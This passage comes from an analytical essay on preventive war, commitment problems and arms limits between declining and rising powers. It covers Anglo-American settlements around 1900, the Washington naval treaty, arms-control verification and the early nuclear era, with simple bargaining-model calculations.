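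The treaty was weakest on territorial disputes, where the commitment problem was most serious. The encyclopedia entry *Olney-Pauncefote Treaty* explains that it made awards binding in disputes about money and in most others that did not involve land. Territorial disputes could go to a court of three American and three British judges, but its award would not bind either country if more than one judge dissented. A country could therefore lose land only if at least two of its own judges voted against it.

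The Senate would not accept even this treaty. In March 1897 the Thames Star's *The Arbitration Treaty* reported that the Foreign Relations Committee had removed the umpire and replaced the judges with presidential nominees whom the Senate would have to confirm. Voteview's *55th Congress > Senate > Vote 34* shows that the weakened treaty still failed on 5 May, with 43 votes in favour and 26 against, three short of the necessary two-thirds. The countries agreed a more limited treaty in 1908. Three years later, President William Howard Taft tried to remove its exceptions, and the U.S. Senate's *Arbitration with Great Britain* (1911) records that the Senate committee again proposed amendments.

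Peace lasted without a standing legal duty to arbitrate, so such a duty cannot have been necessary for it. This is little evidence of how well a stronger institution would have worked, because the treaty of 1897 would have left each country free to reject the awards it minded most. The separate arbitrations show more clearly how much the United States was willing to concede. It agreed to pay when the fisheries commission ruled against it, and it accepted Venezuela's loss of land. It won both cases where its own territory was at stake, the San Juan Islands and Alaska. Only the San Juan case carried a real risk of losing, because the German emperor could have decided for Britain, while the Alaska tribunal protected the United States almost completely against a loss.

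### The pope's line, 1494

Portugal and Spain could appeal to a higher authority when they divided their overseas claims. After Columbus's first voyage, Pope Alexander VI drew a line through the Atlantic about 320 miles west of the Cape Verde Islands and gave Spain the new lands beyond it. Portugal rejected the line. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 7 June 1494, the two crowns moved it west to a meridian that cuts through what is now eastern Brazil, and Spain accepted Portugal's route to Africa and India. The Belfer Center points out that the agreement held even after exploration showed that Spain had received much more of the Americas, and credits much of this to the threat of excommunication.

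Martin González (2026), in *An Offensive Realist Explanation for the Absence of War*, disputes this account. He objects to treating the case as a power transition because the two countries' relative strength shifted back and forth while both gained on the other powers around the Mediterranean. He also argues that the pope was not a neutral judge, since the papacy behaved like an Italian state with its own interests and in 1493 issued a series of decrees that Spain had asked for.

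On this reading, Portugal signed to gain time. Spain was threatening a limited war in North Africa, and the Portuguese knew that Columbus had not found the way to the Indies. In 1501 Portugal tried and failed to seize Mers el-Kebir, a North African port in the zone assigned to Spain. Martin González finds no sign that Spain responded. Spain took control of Portugal in 1580, when the chance arose.

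His doubts about the pope's authority are convincing, because Portugal refused the original line without being excommunicated and the two crowns negotiated the lasting line themselves. His own explanation is harder to test, because he sorts each country's actions into strategies such as threats, alliances, concessions and delay, and almost any action by either government would fit one of them. The events of 1580 are also weak evidence against the treaty, which divided distant lands and had never protected the Portuguese crown.

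The Treaty of Tordesillas probably lasted for reasons that also helped the Oregon settlement. Its line gave each side what it most wanted at the time, and neither could easily take the rest. Religious authority may have made an open breach more embarrassing, but it did not prevent one in 1501.

### Whether the settlements bound the United States

The settlements satisfied the United States much more than they bound it. A binding settlement would have made it give up something valuable that it was strong enough to take. The best examples of such a concession are the canal tolls and the fisheries award, but both involved modest sums. On larger questions, the United States either got its way or made sure beforehand that it could not lose. It also refused to promise to arbitrate future disputes.

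The settlements were still useful to Britain. Each removed a quarrel that a later American government could have turned into a crisis, and once the borders were agreed, any further claim to land would have openly breached a treaty. Britain also gave up little that it could have held for long, except possibly its veto over the canal.

But this approach worked only because American demands ended. After 1903 Britain still held Canada, which had a long land border with a much more populous neighbour. The treaties defined the border but provided no means of defending it if the United States had wanted more territory.

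## Why Britain did not fear American power

Britain gave way to the United States repeatedly around 1900 without any guarantee that the demands would end. British leaders' letters and defence papers suggest that they did so mainly because they had less to fear than a declining state has in Fearon's theory, although trust mattered too.

### The chance Britain passed up

The best opportunity to stop American growth came in 1862, during the Civil War. According to *As Others Saw Us* (The American Interest, 2011), if Britain and France had recognised the Confederacy, they could have helped split the United States into two republics and left it badly weakened.

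The British government came close to intervening in the war. *Russell's Mediation Plan*, a history that draws on the ministers' letters, shows that on 14 September the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, suggested that Britain and France might recommend a peace based on separation if Washington or Baltimore fell to the South. Lord Russell, the foreign secretary, agreed and wanted to recognise the South if the North refused. But Northern troops checked the Southern advance at Antietam on 17 September, and Palmerston began to hesitate. In November the cabinet rejected a French plan for a six-month armistice that would have lifted the North's blockade of Southern ports.

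The ministers who objected thought Britain might drift into the war. The North had instructed its minister in London to suspend his duties if Britain recognised the South. Palmerston pointed out that American resentment would matter less in the spring, when Britain could reach Canada again and its navy could operate more easily off the American coast. George Cornewall Lewis, the war secretary, warned that Britain would become the sponsor of an independent slaveholding state. Schake told the Henry Jackson Society that Palmerston also feared Lincoln could stir up unrest in Ireland and Scotland, because so many Irish and Scottish emigrants had settled in the North.

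None of these arguments was about stopping a future rival, though at least one politician made that case in public. John Roebuck, a member of parliament, told a banquet in Sheffield, which Palmerston attended, that "a divided America will be a benefit to England." But nearly everyone in London thought America had already divided. *Roebuck's Motion* quotes the novelist Anthony Trollope, who supported the North and had toured the country for months, as writing that North and South were "virtually separated". A government that expects its rival to break up anyway has no reason to fight a preventive war. By the time a Northern victory looked likely, the North had a huge army, and Lincoln's emancipation of slaves had turned British opinion firmly against intervention. The chance that Salisbury later regretted missing was therefore much easier to see in hindsight.

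British leaders did fear that a victorious North would turn on Canada, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Union and Confederate Diplomacy During the Civil War*. In 1867 Britain united several of its North American colonies in a self-governing Canada. *The American Civil War and the British Imperial Dilemma* argues that the British government promoted this union because of the strategic pressure of the war.

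### Nearer rivals

By the time of the Venezuelan crisis of 1895, Britain faced more urgent dangers than the United States. Adams (2002) explains in *Our Brothers Across the Ocean* that the great powers of Europe had formed two alliances and Britain belonged to neither. France and Russia together had almost as many battleships as the Royal Navy, and Treisman quotes the historian Paul Kennedy as saying that most British imperialists considered these two countries the serious rivals. Lord Rosebery, who was prime minister until that summer, said that unless Britain strictly limited its interventions, it would always be "simultaneously engaged in some forty wars."

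Germany soon gave Britain another reason to settle. On 3 January 1896, less than three weeks after President Cleveland's threat over Venezuela, the German emperor publicly congratulated the Boer government of the Transvaal on defeating a raid from British territory. Much of the British public's anger then shifted from the United States to Germany. At the end of the month the finance minister, Michael Hicks Beach, said, according to the London weekly The Spectator, that he expected "a friendly arrangement" with the Americans and that spending on the navy would rise again. Salisbury had warned Hicks Beach only weeks earlier that war with America was a real possibility, so either the danger had passed quickly or Hicks Beach was trying to calm the public.

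Since 1889 Britain had aimed to keep a navy as large as the next two combined. This was enough while France and Russia were the only serious competitors, but once Germany, Japan and the United States had also built modern fleets, a navy of that size could no longer be strong everywhere at once. Selborne (1902), the navy's civilian head, warned against giving each exposed place its own ships, because an enemy that kept its fleet together could destroy the scattered squadrons one by one. That October he told the cabinet that Germany was building its new fleet with a war against Britain in mind.

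American warships alarmed the British much less than German ones did. In 1903, when Congress voted money for five more battleships, The Spectator (1903) welcomed the decision and wrote that the two navies together "ought to be able to police the world". Geography was part of the reason. The German fleet lay just across the North Sea, and with control of that sea it could have cut off Britain's food or covered an invasion. The American fleet was 3,000 miles away, and the American army was small. The United States could have taken Canada and the British West Indies, but it could not easily have threatened Britain itself.

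### Leaving the Americas

Canada was the British possession most exposed to American power. Its border was thousands of miles long, ice closed the St Lawrence River to shipping every winter, and the Americans could attack overland in many places. The Royal Navy could do little to prevent such an attack, although it could retaliate by bombarding American ports and seizing American ships. According to The Spectator (1909), Americans had never minded British control of the sea because they held "a hostage" in Canada, which Britain would lose if it ever used its fleet against them.

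At the end of 1904 the Admiralty began to concentrate its ships nearer home. It abolished the Pacific and South Atlantic squadrons and replaced the one in North American waters with cruisers that visited from Britain. The army soon followed. Britain had asked Canada to pay £250,000 a year towards the defence of Halifax and Esquimalt, the naval bases on its two coasts. According to Auckland Star's *Cablegrams* (1905), Canada preferred to pay the whole cost from July 1905 and take full control. The last British troops left both places in 1906.

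A later paper by the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on strategy, shows how far the planners had stopped preparing for an American war. The paper, in the National Archives' *CAB38-17*, dates from after July 1910 and is about what kind of attack Canada's Pacific coast should be ready to resist. The American base at Seattle was 572 miles from the new port of Prince Rupert, while the nearest base of any other foreign power, Vladivostok in Russia, was almost 4,000 miles away. Yet the planners left the United States out of their calculation because they considered war with it a remote possibility, and because in such a war the Americans could reach many targets by land, where coastal guns would be of no use.

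Only one of these reasons involved trust. The other was resignation, which had influenced British plans for some time. An earlier memorandum had advised giving up the fortress at Esquimalt, partly because it would "inevitably fall" to any American expedition. Britain left the Americas because it expected peace, but also because its ships were more useful elsewhere and its garrisons could not have held out.

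### Kinship, liberalism or necessity

Scholars disagree about how much of Britain's calm came from necessity. Kenneth Bourne, in *Britain and the Balance of Power in North America* (1967), and Aaron Friedberg, in *The Weary Titan* (1988), emphasise strategic overstretch. Charles Kupchan argues in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) that strategic pressure explains only Britain's first concession, and that lasting friendship grew out of the concessions the two sides then exchanged. Schake attributes Britain's calm to a growing sense of sameness. In *The Anglosphere* (2011), Srdjan Vucetic gives a narrower and less flattering version of this idea, in which leaders in both countries believed they belonged to a superior Anglo-Saxon race. John Owen argues in *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace* (1994) that liberals who recognise another country as liberal will oppose war against it.

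| Explanation | What we should find in 1895 | What we should find with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Overstretch (Bourne, Friedberg) | Britain gives way because the stakes are small and other rivals are more dangerous | Britain resists the fleet that threatens its own coast |
| Mutual concessions (Kupchan) | Britain makes a concession and looks for one in return | Britain resists if Germany offers nothing in return |
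| Sameness (Schake) | Public feeling in both countries holds the governments back | Britain resists a country that seems foreign |
| Racial identity (Vucetic) | Leaders see the conflict as one between relatives | Unclear, because many people then thought of Germans as relatives too |
| Shared liberalism (Owen) | Liberals in both countries campaign against war | Britain distrusts a country whose emperor chooses the government |

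Since most of these explanations fit Britain's resistance to Germany, the broad outcome does little to separate them. The details are more helpful.

Many people in Britain felt friendly toward America in 1895. In *Bow to the Hegemon*, an interview with Christopher Nelson, Schake mentions an open letter in which 354 members of parliament, more than half the House of Commons, urged Congress to accept arbitration. Arthur Balfour, Salisbury's nephew and a future prime minister, said that a war with America would have "some of the unnatural horror of a civil war". According to The Spectator, Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, assured Americans that disputing the Monroe Doctrine, their claim that European powers must not expand in the Americas, was "the last thing which enters into our heads".

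Many Americans did not feel the same warmth toward Britain. The Spectator wrote in early January 1896 that opinion in the western and southern states strongly supported Cleveland, and it quoted the explorer H. M. Stanley on the hostility to Britain that had been growing there for years. Congress had backed the president unanimously. Christopher Layne's *Kant or Cant* (1994) uses the crisis as evidence against Owen for this reason. Two liberal countries came close to war, and in Layne's view Britain retreated because it could not risk another enemy. Owen can answer that many Americans, too, soon spoke out for peace. But Britain had both warmer feelings and more enemies than the United States, so the crisis cannot show which of the two made it give way.

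Schake has a good objection to the overstretch explanation. She told Nelson that British leaders worried about the cost of their position throughout the nineteenth century, so the worry cannot explain why their policy changed near its end. But they had more reason to worry in the 1890s, when Britain first faced two rival alliances and several new navies, and from 1899 it was also fighting a difficult war in South Africa.

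The racial explanation fits the dates and Britain's other agreements less well. Adams finds that Anglo-Saxonism became an important influence only with the American war against Spain in 1898, two years after Britain had given way over Venezuela. Chamberlain, who said in 1898 that even a terrible war would be worthwhile if it produced an Anglo-Saxon alliance, was also the main supporter of joining Germany's alliance. Britain allied with Japan in 1902, then settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia, which was neither Anglo-Saxon nor liberal, in 1907. Britain was reducing the number of its possible enemies wherever it could get acceptable terms.

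The evidence for Kupchan's sequence of concessions is better. During the war with Spain, Britain let the Americans use its ports and its telegraph cable from Hong Kong. When the Boer War began a year later, President McKinley refused to press for mediation even though many Americans sympathised with the Boers. Some of the goodwill came from a belief among many Americans that Britain had stopped other European powers from intervening on Spain's side and had blocked German plans at Manila, but Adams says Britain did neither.

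Friendship did not steadily deepen after that. In December 1902 Britain joined Germany in a naval blockade of Venezuela to collect debts, which angered the American public. Adams describes the period after the Alaska decision of 1903 as barren, with no joint policy in East Asia and no progress on the remaining disputes in North America. Yet Britain withdrew its squadrons and garrisons during this period. The timing fits the German naval threat much better than it fits growing friendship, which should have led Britain to withdraw when relations were improving fastest.

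Overstretch is only part of the explanation. The Committee of Imperial Defence also decided to ignore the danger of a Japanese attack on Canada, but only while the alliance with Japan remained in force. Britain had no alliance with the United States, yet the planners still considered war remote. Some of that confidence must have come from the settled disputes, the common language and the habit of seeing Americans as relatives. Britain gave way out of necessity, but the sense of kinship helps explain why so few people in Britain expected to regret it.

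### How much trust peace required

The running example gives a rough idea of how much confidence a declining state needs. Its chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and fighting now is worth 0.70. Suppose that a restrained rising state would go on leaving it the best share it can get today, which is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. An unrestrained one would leave it only 0.4. If q is the probability of restraint, peace is worth at most

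0.1 + 0.9 × [0.9q + 0.4(1 − q)] = 0.46 + 0.45q.

This equals 0.70 when q is 0.24/0.45, or about 53 percent, so the declining state has to think restraint slightly more likely than not. The earlier figure of two in three was higher because it was based on even a restrained rival leaving only 0.8.

A declining state that has other enemies needs less trust in its rising rival to keep the peace. Suppose a war with the rival would expose the declining state to attack elsewhere, so that fighting costs it 0.25 instead of 0.1. War is then worth 0.55 to it, and a 20 percent chance that the rival will show restraint is enough to keep the peace. If the cost rises above 0.34, the declining state prefers peace even with a rival that it is sure will exploit it.

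Britain probably had only a mild form of the commitment problem with the United States. The two countries were quarrelling over a tropical border, a canal that Britain did not plan to build and a strip of Alaskan coast. In a war, Britain could have lost Canada and been left weak against France, Russia and Germany. The United States might well demand more later, but conceding what it was likely to demand would hurt Britain less than a war.

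The British withdrawal may also have given London better evidence about American aims. While a strong fleet guards a region, even an ambitious rising state has good reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals little. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) uses a formal model to show that a declining state can learn more by pulling back, because a hostile state is then more likely to take advantage.

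Suppose Britain thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the United States is restrained, and that a restrained United States would never seize anything. If an unrestrained United States would risk a seizure only 5 percent of the time while the fleet was present, a period without a seizure would raise Britain's confidence in American restraint from 50 to 51 percent. If it would risk one 60 percent of the time after the fleet had left, a period without a seizure would raise that confidence to 71 percent, well above the threshold of 53 percent.

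In *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder applies this argument to the British withdrawal but finds that leaders were largely unaware of the benefit. The test would also have come late. By 1904 the British navy expected to lose a war with the United States, so Britain could have done little if the Americans had behaved badly.

A declining state can also learn about a rival's intentions by pushing back. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models limited containment, which stops short of war. A hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly if its rival opposes it to some extent anyway, so it is more likely to show its real aims. Yoder's earlier study treats British policy towards Germany in the 1890s as an example. Britain could risk learning about the United States by withdrawing, since a mistake would have lost it distant possessions, but it could not take the same risk in the North Sea.

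Britain's belief that the United States would be restrained could keep the peace, but it did not make that restraint enforceable against a later president. American policy could also change quickly. Adams notes that hostility to Britain was a disturbing feature of the 1896 presidential campaign, only months after the Venezuelan crisis had eased.

In the running example, suppose the declining state is certain that its rival's present government is restrained, but in every later period there is some chance that an unrestrained government will permanently replace the restrained one. Once power has shifted, the declining state can no longer correct its mistake by fighting. A risk of just over 8 percent per period is then enough to make war the better choice at the start.

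Britain eventually came to depend on American restraint for its ability to keep fighting the First World War, which it valued far more than a border. Schake told the Henry Jackson Society that the British government studied during the war whether President Wilson could force it to stop fighting, and concluded that he could.

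## Limits on warships and nuclear weapons

The settlements between Britain and the United States fixed borders but did not slow the growth of American power. A rising state can also reassure its rival by limiting its own strength. Britain, the United States and Japan tried this with battleships in the 1920s, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried it with nuclear weapons from the 1970s.

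### Bargaining over power itself

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state that risks a preventive attack does not give up some of its future strength. In the usual models, two states divide only the territory in dispute, and the balance of power changes by itself. In Chadefaux's model, each offer also divides the weapons and other resources that will determine each state's odds of winning a war in the next period. The two states in this model always reach a peaceful agreement, however large or sudden the shift in power would otherwise have been.

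In the running example, the declining state's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. An arms limit that keeps this chance above about 0.57 is enough for peace. The rising state should prefer the limit to a war, because it would get about 0.30 of the total value even if its rival took the best share available, compared with 0.10 from fighting. If the rising state will later offer its rival only just enough to avoid war, the limit has to be tighter and keep the chance above about 0.77.

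The result depends on the assumptions that there are only two states, that each knows the other's strength and aims, and that they can divide military resources as finely as they like. It also depends on weapons being useful only for fighting, and on states not becoming stronger by holding more of the disputed territory.

Chadefaux shows that war can return when some of these assumptions fail. A country's first nuclear weapon changes the odds of victory in one jump, so there may be no intermediate level to settle on. Economic growth makes people richer as well as strengthening the army, and he doubts that a country such as China would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. A state that disarms to satisfy one rival also weakens itself against all the others.

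The model also leaves out cheating. It has only two periods, and the division of weapons in the first sets the odds in the second. Real states can rebuild their weapons, so an arms limit replaces a promise to limit future demands with a promise not to rearm. This helps only if the declining state can detect rearmament early enough to respond while it is still strong.

In one of Chadefaux's own examples, the eighteenth-century French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. But France went to war with Britain in 1778 anyway, so his restraint may only have delayed the conflict.

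### The Great Lakes, 1817

During the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build warships on the lakes along the Canadian border. By the end, Britain had a 112-gun ship on Lake Ontario. Rapids on the St Lawrence River kept seagoing warships out, so each side depended on what it could build on the shore.

In April 1817 Richard Rush, the acting American secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, exchanged notes that ended their naval race on the lakes. Each country could keep one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound gun. Either country could leave the agreement with six months' notice.

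The equal limits favoured Britain, because it had to bring guns and rigging across the Atlantic while the American population near the lakes was growing quickly. As well as relying on the agreement, Britain went on fortifying Kingston, its main base on Lake Ontario, and dug a canal to supply it without using the exposed part of the St Lawrence.

Both countries later broke the limits. Britain armed extra ships after rebellions in Canada in 1837 and 1838, and in 1843 the United States launched an iron steamer of nearly six times the permitted size. In 1864, after Confederate agents had raided Vermont from Canada, the American government gave notice that it would leave, but it changed its mind before the six months were up.

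The Rush-Bagot agreement survived these breaches because they could do little harm to either side. A few more ships on the lakes were easy to see and did not decide who would control Canada, since the United States could invade it by land. The agreement saved both countries money and removed a source of alarm, but it was too narrow to limit the shift in power between them.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

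Britain still had the largest navy at the end of the First World War, but the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none", and Japan was also expanding its fleet. In July 1919 Edward House, an adviser to President Wilson, warned him that relations with Britain were starting to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the war. Two years later the American government invited the main naval powers to a conference in Washington.

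On 6 February 1922, five countries signed a treaty limiting their capital ships, the largest warships apart from aircraft carriers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The treaty listed every capital ship each country could keep and capped the total tonnage of their replacements. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

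| Country | Capital ships kept | Their tonnage | Ceiling on replacements | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |

The ceilings gave the United States, Britain and Japan a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, while France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. Britain at first kept 16 percent more tonnage than the United States, so the two fleets would become equal only as old ships wore out. Construction of new capital ships mostly stopped for ten years. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, the main exception arose because Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship. In return, the United States finished two nearly complete ships, and Britain, which had no battleships under construction, was allowed to build two.

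The treaty also specified how to destroy the surplus ships. Their owners had to remove the guns, ammunition, aiming equipment and other items within six months, and sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets within eighteen months. Chadefaux counts 15 existing and 11 unfinished American ships among the losses, though Henry Stimson, a later secretary of state, spoke of 13 older battleships besides the new ones. By either count this was a costly signal, because the United States destroyed ships it had already paid for and would need years to replace.

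A further article banned new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands. The United States agreed not to fortify the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands any further, but the ban did not cover Hawaii. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island chains, and Britain accepted it on Hong Kong. Singapore lay west of the restricted area, and Britain later built its main Asian naval base there. Fleets need docks and fuel near where they fight, so the ban made it harder for the United States and Japan to attack each other across the ocean.

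Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the Americans would also have to cut theirs. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the head of Japan's delegation, saw that such limits could work in Japan's favour. In an unlimited race, American industry could have left Japan with much less than three-fifths of the American tonnage.

The conference also ended Britain's alliance with Japan, which dated from 1902. American leaders disliked the alliance because they feared having to fight both navies at once. In a separate treaty, whose draft appears in Directory and Chronicle's *Washington Conference Resolutions, 1921* (1922), the United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect each other's rights in their Pacific island possessions and to consult if a dispute arose. The treaty ended the alliance once all four had ratified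 it. Britain thus gave up an ally in return for a promise to consult. It had already withdrawn its squadrons from American waters, and it now depended more on American goodwill in the Pacific too.

### Counting battleships

The Washington treaty had no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the signatories didn't need any. Battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in open shipyards where spies and journalists could see them. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that, on the number of ships and the size of their guns, "there can be no real doubt as to the facts".

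Slow construction matters as much as size. Suppose a spy has an even chance of noticing a secret project in any given year. A battleship that takes four years to build has only a 6 percent chance of staying hidden until it is finished. If a factory can convert a civilian aircraft into a bomber in three months, the conversion has an 84 percent chance of staying hidden.

A treaty may not be necessary if one state can see another arming. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a model he built with Alexandre Debs in which most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments. If a rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, the rising state does not invest, and peace holds. Here the threat of war imposes the limit, whereas Chadefaux's states reach one by bargaining. Either method could have limited battleships, but in the 1920s no state was threatening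 to attack to stop their construction.

Spies were better at counting ships than at measuring them. The Admiralty admitted that a small excess in tonnage could go unnoticed, but thought a large one would be noticed. Italy and Japan built cruisers (warships smaller and faster than battleships) that were well above their official size. After Japan left the treaty system, it hid the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, and foreign navies badly underestimated the ship's tonnage and guns.

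### Cruisers and Japan's departure

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies therefore competed by building cruisers of the largest permitted size. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain said it needed 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes. The Americans wanted equality at a lower total, with larger ships, and the talks failed.

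Weeks later Robert Vansittart, head of the Foreign Office's American department, wrote that war with the United States would be "the most futile and damnable of all" but was not unthinkable. Treaty limits on one weapon had shifted the dispute to another. In 1929 Congress approved fifteen more large cruisers.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap by limiting the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the signatories also agreed not to start any replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. In Japan, many right-wing politicians and army officers regarded the treaty as a betrayal. A gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, and Hamaguchi died the following year. Chadefaux uses the attack to show how badly a leader can suffer for bargaining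 away his country's power.

The Japanese navy came to demand equality with the American and British fleets. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of a new naval conference in London. The limits expired at the end of 1936. The notice period gave the other navies time to prepare, but they used little of it.

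The consequences for Japan fit the theory of preventive war quite well. In 1940 Congress voted for an enormous naval expansion. By late 1941 Japan's fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American one, but Japanese planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30 percent by 1944. Japan had become the declining state in the race that Katō had wanted to avoid, and it attacked in December 1941. The naval balance was not the only cause, because an American oil embargo was also pressing Japan to act.

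### Did the treaty restrain the United States?

Britain had accepted naval equality before the conference began, so in this sense the treaty only recorded an earlier decision. In 1920 its government announced that the navy should be no weaker than any other power's, a far less ambitious aim than the old one of matching the next two navies combined.

In return, the Americans agreed under the treaty to stop at equality with the British fleet, and they scrapped the ships that would have taken them past it. In 1913 the United States produced about two and a half times as many manufactured goods as Britain. Its fleet could have become much larger than Britain's if it had grown in proportion to industry.

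It is doubtful whether the United States would have gone further without a treaty. Many in Congress thought the building programme too expensive, and for most of the 1920s and early 1930s the United States built fewer ships than the limits allowed. The treaty probably held back an American lead in the early 1920s, when the ships were already under construction, and made little difference to American building after that.

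The treaty is also weak evidence that arms limits prevent war between a declining and a rising state, because no British government considered attacking the United States to stop its naval programme. The treaty spared both countries an expensive naval race and some bad feeling, which could have made a later crisis worse. But it left American industry free to build a larger fleet once the limits ended, as it did after 1940.

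### Why arms limits are rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't agree to avoid arms races, a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Two states that arm against each other often end up in much the same position as before, but poorer. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove this fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

Inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement has to be transparent enough for the monitoring state to detect cheating, and secure enough that the information does not give that state a large military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states will not reach an agreement.

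In the running example, suppose a limit holds the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.6. Peace can then be worth 0.73 to it, slightly more than the 0.70 it would get from war. But if its inspections, which were meant to protect the agreement, give it information that raises its present chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.85, an immediate attack is worth 0.75, and it has a reason to attack.

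The interwar talks on armies and air forces ran into a version of this problem. Reservists looked like other citizens, and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, a difficulty that checks on AI computing also face. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because its military stores were dangerously low. British ministers worried less that an inspecting country would attack than that France would discover Britain could not keep its promise to defend it, which would weaken their alliance and Britain's own security.

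Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a clearer example of the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. It was also trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Searching his palaces and his security service would have revealed how to reach him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. The United States invaded in 2003.

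Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study, in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very large arms races, but it did not necessarily cause 40 percent of the spending. Governments may also cite secrecy when they object to a treaty for other reasons. Still, the problem explains well why the same governments could limit battleships but not aircraft.

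### The American debate over preventive war

After 1945 the United States faced a sudden shift in power that no treaty limited. It alone had atomic bombs, but its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections, but wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

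Some Americans argued for using the advantage while it lasted. Soon after the war General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the bomb, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech calling for a war "to compel cooperation for peace". President Truman's government disowned the speech. The next month the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

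Military planners had good reason to doubt such claims. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In 1949 an American military study, the Harmon report, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would reduce the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by themselves make it surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in the meantime. The United States therefore could not win quickly when it was safest from retaliation, and by 1953, when it had more than a thousand bombs, the Soviet Union could hit back.

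The objections were moral and political too. NSC 68, the main US strategy paper of 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. In his 1953 letter to Dulles, Eisenhower had raised the idea of choosing when to go to war, but he also worried about what would follow a victory. In 1954 he asked senior officers what anyone could do with a ruined territory stretching from central Germany to the Pacific. That year a military study group proposed that the government consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union became too strong, but the army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, opposed the idea. By the end of the year American policy formally ruled out preventive war.

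In the theory, these objections count as costs of war because they made fighting less attractive. The records do not show which objection mattered most, because all of them applied when leaders rejected the idea. But Soviet promises of restraint played almost no part in the decision.

### How retaliation replaced promises

Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, its promises mattered even less. In the dangerous version of the running example, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and war is worth 0.70 to the declining state while peace is worth at most 0.46. If each side would instead lose 0.3, war is worth only 0.50 to the declining state. Because the rising state would also lose more in a later war, it can credibly leave its rival a share of up to 0.6, which makes peace worth up to 0.64. The declining state then prefers peace, even though the shift in power is as large as before.

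But if the rising state later bargained as hard as it could, it would leave the declining state nothing, and peace would be worth only 0.10 to the declining state. The declining state would then fight even with the higher losses, because war would still be worth 0.50. Each side's loss from war has to reach 0.7 to rule out war under any later bargain. A nuclear war would cause losses at least that large, unlike a war that is merely very damaging.

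Nuclear deterrence requires each side to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, but neither has to believe in the other's restraint. During the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles in hardened underground silos and on submarines, where an attacker could not reliably destroy them.

The danger returns when a weapon threatens that ability. In 1962 the Soviet Union began placing missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States within minutes. Chadefaux treats the crisis as a negotiation over a sudden shift in power. The Soviet Union removed the missiles, and in return the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Both sides withdrew missiles, which was easier to check than a promise not to use them.

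### The ABM Treaty

A defence against missiles can threaten deterrence as much as an offensive weapon. In the example where each side would lose 0.3, suppose the declining state builds a shield that cuts its own loss to 0.1. War is again worth 0.70 to it, compared with 0.64 for peace, so it may attack. The shield would also protect it after a first strike, when its enemy would have fewer missiles left to fire back.

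The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to retaliation. Each could defend only two areas, its capital and one missile field, with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they agreed to cut this to one area each. Since each country had more than 1,000 land-based missiles, neither could stop a major attack. The treaty also banned interceptors on ships, aircraft, satellites and mobile launchers, which a country could have used to extend its defences quickly.

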